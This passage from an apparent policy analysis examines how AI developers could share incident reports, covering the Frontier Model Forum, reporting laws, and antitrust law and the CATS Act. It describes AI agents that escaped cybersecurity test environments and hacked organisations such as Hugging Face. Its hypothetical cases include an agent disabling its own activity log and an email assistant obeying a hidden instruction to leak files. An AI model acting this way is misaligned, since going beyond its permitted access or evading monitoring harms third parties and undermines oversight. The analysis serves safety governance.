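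In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported on the agreement's first year. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members had exchanged information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. Its issue brief says the exchanges led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

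These are the Forum's own statements, and they include no example of one company's warning leading to a particular fix at another. The Forum has not published how many warnings members sent, how long they took to send them, or whether the warnings named the model and version involved. A shared collection of jailbreaks would let recipients test their own products, but they couldn't use it to calculate an incident rate without counts of incidents and sessions.

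Many developers are outside the agreement, including SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found no public evidence that SpaceXAI systematically shared incident data with other companies. Smaller Western developers such as Mistral AI and Cohere are also outside the agreement, as are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Chinese rules require providers to report unlawful content and misuse by users to the authorities, but those reports don't go to American rivals.

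Gray Swan's competition showed that attacks that beat the best-defended models often work on others too, so companies outside the Forum may need its warnings more than members do. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May, it was still working on the expansion.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's issue brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in which each participant gives and receives information. Incident reporting is a formal, normally one-way notice to a government body after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, and the affected developer's own staff do most of that work.

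A drug trial's expedited safety report serves the first two purposes at once, but the Forum prefers to keep them separate. It warns that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if joining an exchange could trigger a duty to report. It also wants reporting deadlines that leave time for analysis, since a company that must explain the cause within days may get it wrong.

That concern is reasonable, but drug sponsors face the same problem, and they report a suspicion without settling everything first, then send what they learn later. The separation could also leave rivals knowing less about a catastrophe than about a near miss, because a company could share the near miss through the Forum but report the catastrophe to a government and choose not to tell its rivals.

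### What governments receive

Three sets of rules cover the reports that AI developers send to governments. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it.

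| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which developers | Those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure |
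| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | The state | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
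| What other developers receive | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 | No direct report | No direct report |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also covers loss of control of a model, tampering with a model, and theft of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An email assistant that leaked thousands of customers' files would probably not qualify.

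California exempts individual reports from its public records law. The yearly summary will combine the reports and leave out names, so other developers may not learn what happened in each case. It will also often come too late to warn them.

The European code requires the most detailed incident reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a report must give the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signatories must also look for incidents in the news, research papers and public databases, and give users and businesses a way to report them. This helps a developer find incidents involving its own models, but nobody has to send the resulting report to a rival with a similar model.

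Governments could still warn or question other developers after receiving one company's report, as the FDA did with the myeloma trials. These rules give authorities some of the information they would need but set no deadline for passing a warning on.

### Promised alerts, private talks and public databases

The Paris Call, a declaration signed in Paris on November 9, 2026, goes further than the reporting laws by mentioning exchanges between companies. In its third commitment, governments, researchers and developers promise to work on information sharing, reporting and early warning, and they call rapid alert systems essential. The text covers serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and early signs of serious harm (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

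The wording on companies is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information between AI companies, among others, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They don't set up an alert system, set a deadline or require anyone to share information. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

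The Paris Call includes some companies that are not in the Forum. The Dutch government's list of signatories includes Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, along with Forum members Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Meta are not on that list or on the slightly different one in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), which notes that others can still sign. So neither the Forum nor the Paris Call includes all the main Western developers.

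On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane compared this with safety cooperation among airlines and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. A US bill called the CATS Act would provide such a waiver for some exchanges. Lehane did not say whether the three companies were exchanging incident reports.

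Developers can also consult public databases. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards and gives its reasons for classifying each one. Any developer can read it, including those that have joined no sharing agreement, but it can hardly warn them about an incident that nobody has made public. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), for example, has the same date as OpenAI's disclosure, and its AI-written summary is three sentences long. With that much, another developer could look for something similar, but could not compare safeguards or calculate a rate.

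The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center where organizations would share information about AI security threats, to help critical industries such as energy and banking defend themselves. This overlaps with the Forum's work on threats, but differs from pooling reports of harms among the companies that make the models.

### How one disclosure led to another

The events behind that OECD entry are the best public example of one AI developer's warning reaching others. In 2026, agents from several companies got out of cybersecurity tests and into other organizations' real systems. These were testing incidents, not deployment incidents, because no customer was using the models, but the affected organizations had not agreed to take part.

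| Date in 2026 | Event | Who then knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion by an AI agent | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own models, tells Hugging Face and publishes | Everyone |
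| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its own records and finds three incidents | Anthropic |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies its testing partner, Irregular, and contacts the three organizations | Irregular and two of the organizations; Anthropic could not reach the third |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the other developers concerned | Google, among others |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes | Everyone |
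| August 6 | Meta confirms a similar incident after a press report | Everyone |
| September 18 | Google confirms three incidents after a press report | Everyone |

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin a review of its own records two days later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company examined 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the review and had found all three incidents by the second. The earliest dated from April, so the incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed them either.

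This is good evidence for premise 3 of the argument from analogy, that a rival can act on a report about someone else's product. The two companies' failures were different, since OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's had an internet connection that Anthropic believed was switched off. But any developer could still check its own records for a model that had reached the internet during a test that was supposed to be sealed, and Anthropic could do so without knowing the name of OpenAI's model.

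A second warning was private. Irregular ran tests for several developers, and its environment had the same fault in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that the relevant labs heard in late July, which would be within about four days of Anthropic's notice. In a drug trial, the nearest equivalent would be a research firm that tests rival companies' drugs at the same site and finds a fault in its own equipment. The firm can warn all its clients without telling any of them what happened to the others.

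The public learned about these cases much more slowly. Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune (2026) only after another outlet reported it. Google notified the organizations its model had broken into but made no public statement for about seven weeks. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think the incidents required a public statement. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) adds that Google had still not identified the model.

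Google's silence probably did little harm to developers who had read Anthropic's account, which already contained the warning. But a reader with only that account could have attributed the problem to a misunderstanding between one company and its tester, whereas incidents at three developers pointed to a fault in something they shared. Irregular confirmed this in August, when it said Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, according to a Reuters report in The News.

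The longest delay in the episode was inside OpenAI. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the public disclosure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not know what the other team had seen, and that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on June 27 that gave OpenAI another chance to respond sooner. OpenAI published within a day of connecting its agents to the intrusion, so a rule requiring it to notify rivals within 15 days of its own determination would have made no difference.

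Anthropic didn't mention the Forum when it explained why it searched, although Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all members. Members may have exchanged warnings they haven't made public. But OpenAI published so soon after tracing the intrusion that a private alert at that point could have reached its rivals only about a day earlier. An alert in late May or June could have reached them weeks earlier, if OpenAI had recognized what it was seeing.

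Deployment incidents may be harder to share in this way. The evidence here was in the companies' own test records, which Anthropic could search in two days without reading a customer's messages. It also helped that Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. If an email assistant leaks a customer's files, the developer may be the only company able to connect the leak to its product.

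### Present arrangements beside a trial's

No present arrangement for AI combines a legal duty to report with a requirement to tell other developers.

| | US drug trial | Forum agreement | Reports to governments | Public disclosures in the 2026 episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipients | FDA and all investigators using the sponsor's drug | Other Forum members | A government body | Everyone |
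| Speed | 15 days; for deaths and threats to life, also 7 days, to FDA | No published deadline | From 24 hours to 15 days | 1 day after OpenAI traced the intrusion, 6 days after Anthropic found its incidents, about 7 weeks after Google heard of its own |
| Obligation | Legal duty | Voluntary | Legal duty, often only for severe harm | The companies chose what to publish, two of them after press reports |
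| Detail | The drug, the reaction and an analysis of similar cases | Attacks, threats and dangerous abilities; unclear whether members name the model | Most detailed under the EU code, which asks for the cause and the model's role | Model names and a count of test runs from Anthropic; no model name from Google |
| Follow-up | The sponsor investigates, sends relevant new findings and may have to stop the trial | No published procedure | Under the EU code, updates every four weeks and a final report | OpenAI published a technical report after 36 days, and outside researchers reviewed its models' behavior |

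AI developers are already ahead of drug companies in whom they warn, because Forum members have a standing agreement to share warnings with direct competitors. They could add deployment incidents to that agreement as a fourth category without building a new institution.

The biggest difference is that a Forum member, unlike a trial sponsor, can recognize a serious hazard, fix its own product and tell no one. If the hazard meets a state's definition of a reportable one, the company must tell the government, but its rivals may still hear nothing.

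The speed and detail of disclosure also depend on the company. Anthropic published how many test runs it had examined. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Other developers can compare their own rate with that one only if they search as thoroughly and count in the same way.

Follow-up is also less certain than in clinical trials, where investigators tell the drug's sponsor about any further serious reactions. Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations and encouraged other AI companies to do the same, but none of them had to do so or tell Anthropic what they found.

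## Competition law

A developer that discovers a dangerous failure could email its rivals about it, but its lawyers might object. To protect competition, US antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do and sometimes what they may tell one another. Premise 4 of the argument from analogy is that the law allows rivals to exchange incident reports. Sponsors of clinical trials seldom have to ask whether it does, because they ordinarily don't report to rivals.

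The premise mostly holds when a report only describes what went wrong. It becomes doubtful when a report includes usage figures or release plans, and it usually fails when competitors agree to hold back a product.

### What rivals may tell each other

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without asking whether they did any harm. Agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this group.

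Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, perhaps by improving their products. The plaintiff can then reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

Courts normally judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason, unless it is part of a price-fixing scheme or something similar. An exchange can harm competition even if nobody agrees on a price. If two companies tell each other their sales every week, each can quickly see when the other has won customers with a discount, and can match it. Neither then gains much by offering discounts, so prices stay high.

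Two Supreme Court cases show the difference between a harmless exchange of information and a harmful one. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), a trade association gave flooring manufacturers average costs and summaries of past sales, and the Court allowed it. In *Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest price they had given a particular customer. The Court found this illegal, although the companies had not agreed on what to charge.

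In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies that compared salaries, a federal appeals court described what makes an exchange of information between competitors legally riskier. The risk is higher if the information is current, detailed, attributable to a particular company and not public. It is also higher in a market with few sellers, such as the market for the most advanced AI models.

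A useful incident report has most of these warning signs, because it must be recent and specific, and naming the model identifies the company. But it usually contains little that is commercially sensitive. For example, knowing that developer A's email assistant followed a hidden instruction doesn't help developer B set its prices.

Lawyers still have reason to be careful, because private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses plus legal fees, and US states can sue too.

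### Assurances for cybersecurity

Fear of antitrust law once made companies hesitate to warn each other about hackers, too. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, tried to reassure them by declaring that it was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The agencies distinguished information about cyber threats, which is usually technical, from information about prices, output or business plans. Examples of technical information include the signature of a malicious program or the address an attack came from. The agencies' reasoning also fits a description of a jailbreak well.

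The agencies could say how they would use their own powers, but they could not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law when they share certain threat information or help each other for cybersecurity purposes.

But Congress gave the 2015 Act an expiry date. The Act lapsed for about six weeks in fall 2025, and Congress then revived it for short periods. In November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries were asking lawmakers to extend its protections through 2035 in the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*).

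Even a permanent version would cover only some AI incidents. The attack on the email assistant is arguably a cyber threat, but a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine is not.

The agencies have withdrawn other assurances. Statement 6, a 1996 policy on health care, described which exchanges of price and cost data between hospitals or doctors the agencies would ordinarily not challenge. An exchange qualified if a third party managed it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, with none accounting for more than 25% of any figure. The agencies withdrew Statement 6 in 2023. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000.

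The agencies have asked for public comments on a replacement, and several research groups have urged them to address AI security. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July 2026, according to *The Prompt* (2026), for which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, surveyed a panel of antitrust experts that includes former senior enforcers. Several panelists wanted the agencies to bring back safe harbors, which are clear descriptions of conduct that the agencies will not challenge. One wrote that lawyers had relied on Statement 6 for nearly three decades, in many industries besides health care. In November, most of the panelists who answered a question about AI safety cooperation still wanted guidance on it.

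### The CATS Act, clause by clause

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, or CATS Act, would give AI companies a protection modeled on the 2015 Act. Its sponsors are mainly concerned about distillation, in which a company trains a model on answers from someone else's model. A summary of the bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office gives the example of Chinese labs that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models.

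The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the bill's text, covers six risks:

1. **Hostile states.** China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or an organization they control steals, distills, weaponizes, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. **Weapons.** AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
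3. **Critical infrastructure.** AI disrupts essential systems, with a likely significant effect on security or on national public health or safety.
4. **Loss of oversight.** AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down.
5. **Self-improvement.** AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
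6. **Unauthorized access.** AI is open to intrusion or tampering that creates a substantial risk of any of those harms, or that benefits one of the four states.

The definition refers to AI's "potential" to do these things, so a company could share a warning before any harm occurred.

The bill has two exemptions. One lets companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. The other lets them agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI in order to reduce such a risk.

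Companies that exchange information must do so in good faith and exclusively to study, prevent or reduce a covered risk. This still allows an insubstantial part of the exchange to have another purpose. A call about a jailbreak would probably keep its protection if someone briefly mentioned a new product, but not if the engineers spent half the call comparing launch dates.

A company that receives information must use it for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. It could share a rival's incident report with its safety engineers but not its sales staff, much as a trial sponsor restricts access to unblinded results.

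**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company accused of breaking antitrust law must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption allows. The exemption would help a company win a lawsuit but would not prevent one, so the company would need to keep records of what it sent and why.

The exemption for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. Usage figures are not on this list, so companies could exchange them if needed to address a covered risk.

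Companies need not notify anyone before sharing information. Before coordinating a delay, they must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they do not have to wait for approval. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might never learn that competitors had agreed to hold back a product.

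**Injunctions.** The attorney general could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent an injunction if the companies failed to prove their defense, or if the attorney general showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

### Incidents outside the six risks

The sponsors wrote the bill for threats to national security and for loss of control over AI, and many ordinary deployment incidents involve neither.

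| Deployment incident | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent disables its own activity log | Very likely | People can no longer monitor it properly |
| An agent copies a customer database to an outside server, though nobody asked it to | Probably, if it got around its controls | The case is weaker if its owner had simply given it wide permissions |
| A hidden instruction makes an email assistant send out private files | Unclear | Theft of a customer's files is not a listed harm, but the attacker took control of the assistant and may have worked for a hostile state |
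| An agent tries to wire a company's savings to a stranger | Unclear | It acted without permission, but its owner may still have been able to stop it |
| A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine | No | None of the six risks covers wrong medical advice |
| A user in distress dies after weeks of conversations with a chatbot | No | None of the six risks covers harm to an individual user's mental health |

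The email assistant is a difficult case because the answer may depend on who the attacker was. If a Chinese intelligence agency stole the files, the incident fits the category of unauthorized access, but if an ordinary criminal did, it may not. The developer often won't know who the attacker was in the first few days. Its lawyers could argue that a weakness open to criminals is also open to spies, and that the word "potential" covers both. That argument is reasonable, but the developer would have to prove it in court.

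An exchange outside the six risks would still fall under the rule of reason, and the bill would not make it illegal. But the bill has no clause confirming this, and a cautious lawyer might treat the six risks as a complete list of what competitors may discuss. Congress could prevent that reading by adding a sentence stating that other exchanges remain as lawful as before. It could also add a category for serious physical harm to users, which would cover the dangerous dose.

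### Where the bill stands

The sponsors first tried to attach an exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta offered a version, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would also have required companies planning a coordinated delay to notify the FTC. Either agency could have removed the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Few companies would have felt safe relying on an exemption that an agency could remove on such vague grounds.

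Senators Schiff and Jim Banks filed their own amendment on July 13. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate ordered it to lie on the table, meaning senators could take it up later but had not adopted it. Both amendments protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. The CATS Act also protects the agreement to delay.

Schiff, Banks, Latta and Representative George Whitesides introduced the CATS Act as a separate bill on July 23. Its supporters include Google, the AI safety group Encode AI and an organization through which health care companies share information about security threats. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation, though by then the effort had become part of a wider fight over AI safety. In November, antitrust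 experts were still debating whether Congress should pass any exemption.

### Five messages between rivals

Suppose developer A finds that a hidden instruction makes its email assistant send out private files. Developer A could send developer B any of five messages.

| Message from A to B | Risk under current US law | What the CATS Act would add | Safer alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "This attack works on many models, including ours" | Low | An exemption, if the weakness poses a covered risk | None needed |
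| "It worked on version 4 of our assistant" | Low, if version 4 is already on sale | The same | Leave out versions that are not yet public |
| "Version 4 had six leaks in 20 million sessions this month" | Moderate | The same, since the bill forbids price and cost information but not usage figures | Send the figures to a third party |
| "We are delaying our next release because of this" | Moderate, and higher if B then delays too | Perhaps an exemption for the message, but none for a joint delay without notice | Describe the failure to B and announce the delay publicly |
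| "Let us both withdraw the feature" | High | An exemption only for a covered risk, and only after written notice | Each company decides alone, or a regulator orders both to act |

The description of the attack closely resembles the technical information that the agencies approved in 2014. B can use it to fix its own assistant, and both companies remain free to compete on price and quality. If anyone sued, A and B could cite safer products as a benefit to competition.

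Adding the model version makes the report attributable to A, but it reveals little about A's business if customers can already buy that version. The name of an unreleased model could reveal what A plans to sell and roughly when. B's sales staff could also cite the failure when trying to win A's customers. That might hurt A, but antitrust law doesn't protect A from competition.

Usage figures are riskier because they are current, detailed and commercially sensitive. If A's sessions suddenly rose by a third, B could guess that A had cut its prices. Sending the figures only to a third party would be safer.

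The conditions in Statement 6 are a useful benchmark for such an arrangement, although they concerned health care prices and no longer apply. Five developers with 20 million sessions each would meet the limit on size, because each accounts for 20% of the total. If one developer had 120 million sessions and the other four had 20 million each, the largest would account for 60%, and rivals could infer a lot about it from the total. The requirement that data be three months old would also be a problem, because developers may have replaced the model by then. Developers could send technical warnings immediately and let the third party publish totals later.

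Using a third party leaves some legal questions open. One of the Chamber's panelists wanted the agencies to clarify how they view data sharing through vendors that several competitors use. If a reviewer told B about A's release plans, that would create much the same problem as A telling B directly.

The message about the delay reveals what A will do next, the kind of information companies usually guard most closely. B can then delay its own release without fearing that A will take its customers. If B replied "understood" and postponed its release a week later, a plaintiff would have evidence of an agreement, although the message alone is not one. A's engineers could give B the same safety information without mentioning the delay, by describing how serious the failure is and what tests reveal it.

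If A and B agree to withdraw the feature, they limit what customers can buy, and a court might hold the agreement illegal without weighing its effects. Even if the court did weigh them, under the rule of reason, safety may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding because it feared that cheap work would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defense, holding that companies cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

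A regulator can achieve the same result without an agreement between rivals. When the FDA halted trials of similar myeloma drugs in 2017, the sponsors stopped because it ordered them to, and none had to consult a competitor.

### Sharing incidents and slowing down together

Most of the public debate over an AI antitrust exemption concerns agreements to slow development, not exchanges of incident reports. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew a hostile response when he called for a slowdown and for an exemption that would let rivals coordinate it.

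FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later described the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). This criticism also concerned a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

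A lawsuit that month made a similar accusation. Four AI companies had publicly agreed to slow their technology, and the plaintiffs call this an illegal pact to shortchange paying customers, according to Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026). A win for the plaintiffs would not make it illegal to describe a jailbreak to a rival. But plaintiffs in such a case can demand the companies' internal records, and a safety message that mentioned release dates could help prove a pact. Lawyers may become more cautious about even harmless messages as a result.

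Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' push for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they also propose a way to structure safety talks. Most of the panelists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. The Chamber asked them how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Of the seven published answers, two opposed any special treatment, four wanted guidance without an exemption, and one accepted either guidance or an exemption.

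One panelist warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the companies settled. An AI pool could do similar damage if its members agreed not to fix a problem until everyone was ready. A pool that only exchanged warnings would leave each member free to fix problems without waiting for the others.

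Another panelist preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. But this is also a weakness, as developers learned in 2024 when the agencies withdrew the general guidelines without replacing them.

Schnabel and Crane make the main argument for legislation in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the CATS Act's sponsors on the bill. They argue that engineers need to contact their counterparts quickly, while lawyers need time to analyze the facts of each exchange. A company can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a planned collaboration, but the answer often takes months. Small companies can least afford the legal work, and guidance would not protect any company from lawsuits by private plaintiffs or states.

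Their best evidence of harm concerns distillation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Countering distillation is a harder legal problem than sharing incident reports, because competitors that jointly cut off a customer suspected of it could be accused of a boycott, while sharing incident reports doesn't require them to refuse anyone's business.

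Schnabel and Crane's argument about delay is also weaker for a permanent incident pool. Developers could design the pool, ask the Justice Department to review its rules and get an answer before the first incident, so an engineer who finds an attack wouldn't have to wait months for a review before sharing it.

The CATS Act combines an exemption for sharing information with a much more controversial one for coordinated delays. If Congress separated the two, it could protect incident reports without deciding whether AI companies may slow down together.

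### European law

A US exemption would not protect developers in Europe, where most of the Forum's members also do business. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement, and exchanging information can qualify as one.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors use tests similar to the American ones. Exchanges are riskier when the information is recent, detailed and commercially sensitive, and safer when it is old, public or combined so that nobody can identify a company. The Commission can treat an exchange about future prices or other plans as illegal by its nature, without showing any effect.

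European law is stricter about messages that only one side sends. If B receives A's confidential plans and stays in the market, the law presumes that B takes them into account unless B can show otherwise, for example by publicly objecting. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's highest court held that a single meeting could be enough. The message "we are delaying our next release" is therefore probably more legally risky in Europe than in the US, for B as well as A.

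The description of the attack should be safe to share in both places, since it reveals no commercial plans. If an exchange does restrict competition, the companies can defend it by proving that it brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is necessary and that enough competition remains. Safer products could count as a benefit. But the companies would struggle to prove that they needed to see each other's session counts if a third party could do the calculation.

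In September 2026 the EU's competition chief argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That argument is a reason to distrust a joint slowdown, but it hardly counts against sharing warnings, because companies that know about the same attack can still compete to have the best defense. A senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

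### How much of the barrier is law

Lawyers' caution is most of the barrier to sharing descriptions of attacks and failures. Schnabel and Crane themselves write that some sharing about AI security is presumably legal already, and that the 2015 Act may have changed little about what was legal. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks under a contract, and OpenAI's policy chief saw no need for a waiver to cover the company's safety work with Anthropic and Google.

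Sharing current usage figures carries legal risk, but a third party can remove most of it. The law itself is the barrier to joint delays and withdrawals, and only Congress or a regulator's order could reliably remove that barrier.

A company's lawyers can still block a lawful warning out of caution. A lawyer who approves one gets little credit if it prevents a leak at a rival, but may be blamed if it leads to a lawsuit. AI developers may therefore send too few warnings. The drug sponsors that sent FDA's cancer office too many reports, by contrast, did so because they feared punishment for withholding them.

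A statute would reassure these lawyers most, but developers could agree on a standard form without one. The form would have fields for the attack, the type of system and the released model version, but none for prices, usage or release plans. If the lawyers approved the form once, and the Justice Department reviewed it in advance, engineers could use it without asking for permission each time.

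## Liability, trade secrets, privacy and securities law

A safety report that raises no antitrust problem may still create other legal risks. If developer A warns its rivals about the hidden instruction that made its email assistant leak files, a customer whose files leaked can sue A and demand a copy of the report, as can a regulator without suing. The report may also reveal how A's safeguards work or what the customer wrote, and someone who reads it before it becomes public could profit by selling A's shares.

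### Lawsuits

In a US civil case, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. The plaintiff can then use a company's own statements as evidence against it. Suppose A's report includes the sentence "our filter missed the instruction because we neglected to update it after March". Rivals need to know how old the filter was so they can check their own, but a jury would probably read the sentence as an admission of fault.

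The warning also creates a risk for the companies that receive it. If developer B reads it in May, does nothing and leaks files in the same way in June, B's customers can argue that B knew about the danger. A cautious lawyer at B might prefer that the company not receive warnings.

Drug sponsors have some protection against the first problem. Under the last paragraph of the safety reporting rule in the eCFR, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused or contributed to the harm, and the sponsor "need not admit, and may deny" that the report is such an admission. This still applies if FDA releases the report. The disclaimer suits a rule that requires sponsors to report suspicions long before they are sure of the cause.

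However, the disclaimer does not stop a plaintiff from obtaining the report or using it to show when the sponsor learned of the problem. AI developers could put a similar disclaimer on their form, though a court might give it less weight than one in a federal regulation. Developers could also leave out judgments about fault. For example, a report could state that a filter was last updated in March without calling it "neglected", and rivals would still have the information they need.

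### The privilege for hospital reports

Congress gave hospitals much stronger protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organization, an outside body that studies such reports. The analysis is then privileged, so the hospital can refuse to produce it in court. The purpose is to encourage the reporting and analysis of medical errors, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product*.

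The Act's privilege, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 299b–22*, blocks subpoenas, discovery and freedom of information requests, and keeps the analysis out of evidence. Each patient safety organization must have contracts with more than one provider, and those providers may compete for the same patients. In that respect the Act is a closer precedent for an AI pool than the drug trial rule.

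A company that shows its lawyer's confidential advice to an outsider usually loses the right to withhold it in court. Under the Act, however, when a hospital shares a privileged analysis for patient safety work, both the hospital and the recipient keep the privilege. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses an identifiable analysis without permission faces a penalty of up to $10,000 each time.

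| | Hospital, under the 2005 Act | Equivalent for an AI developer |
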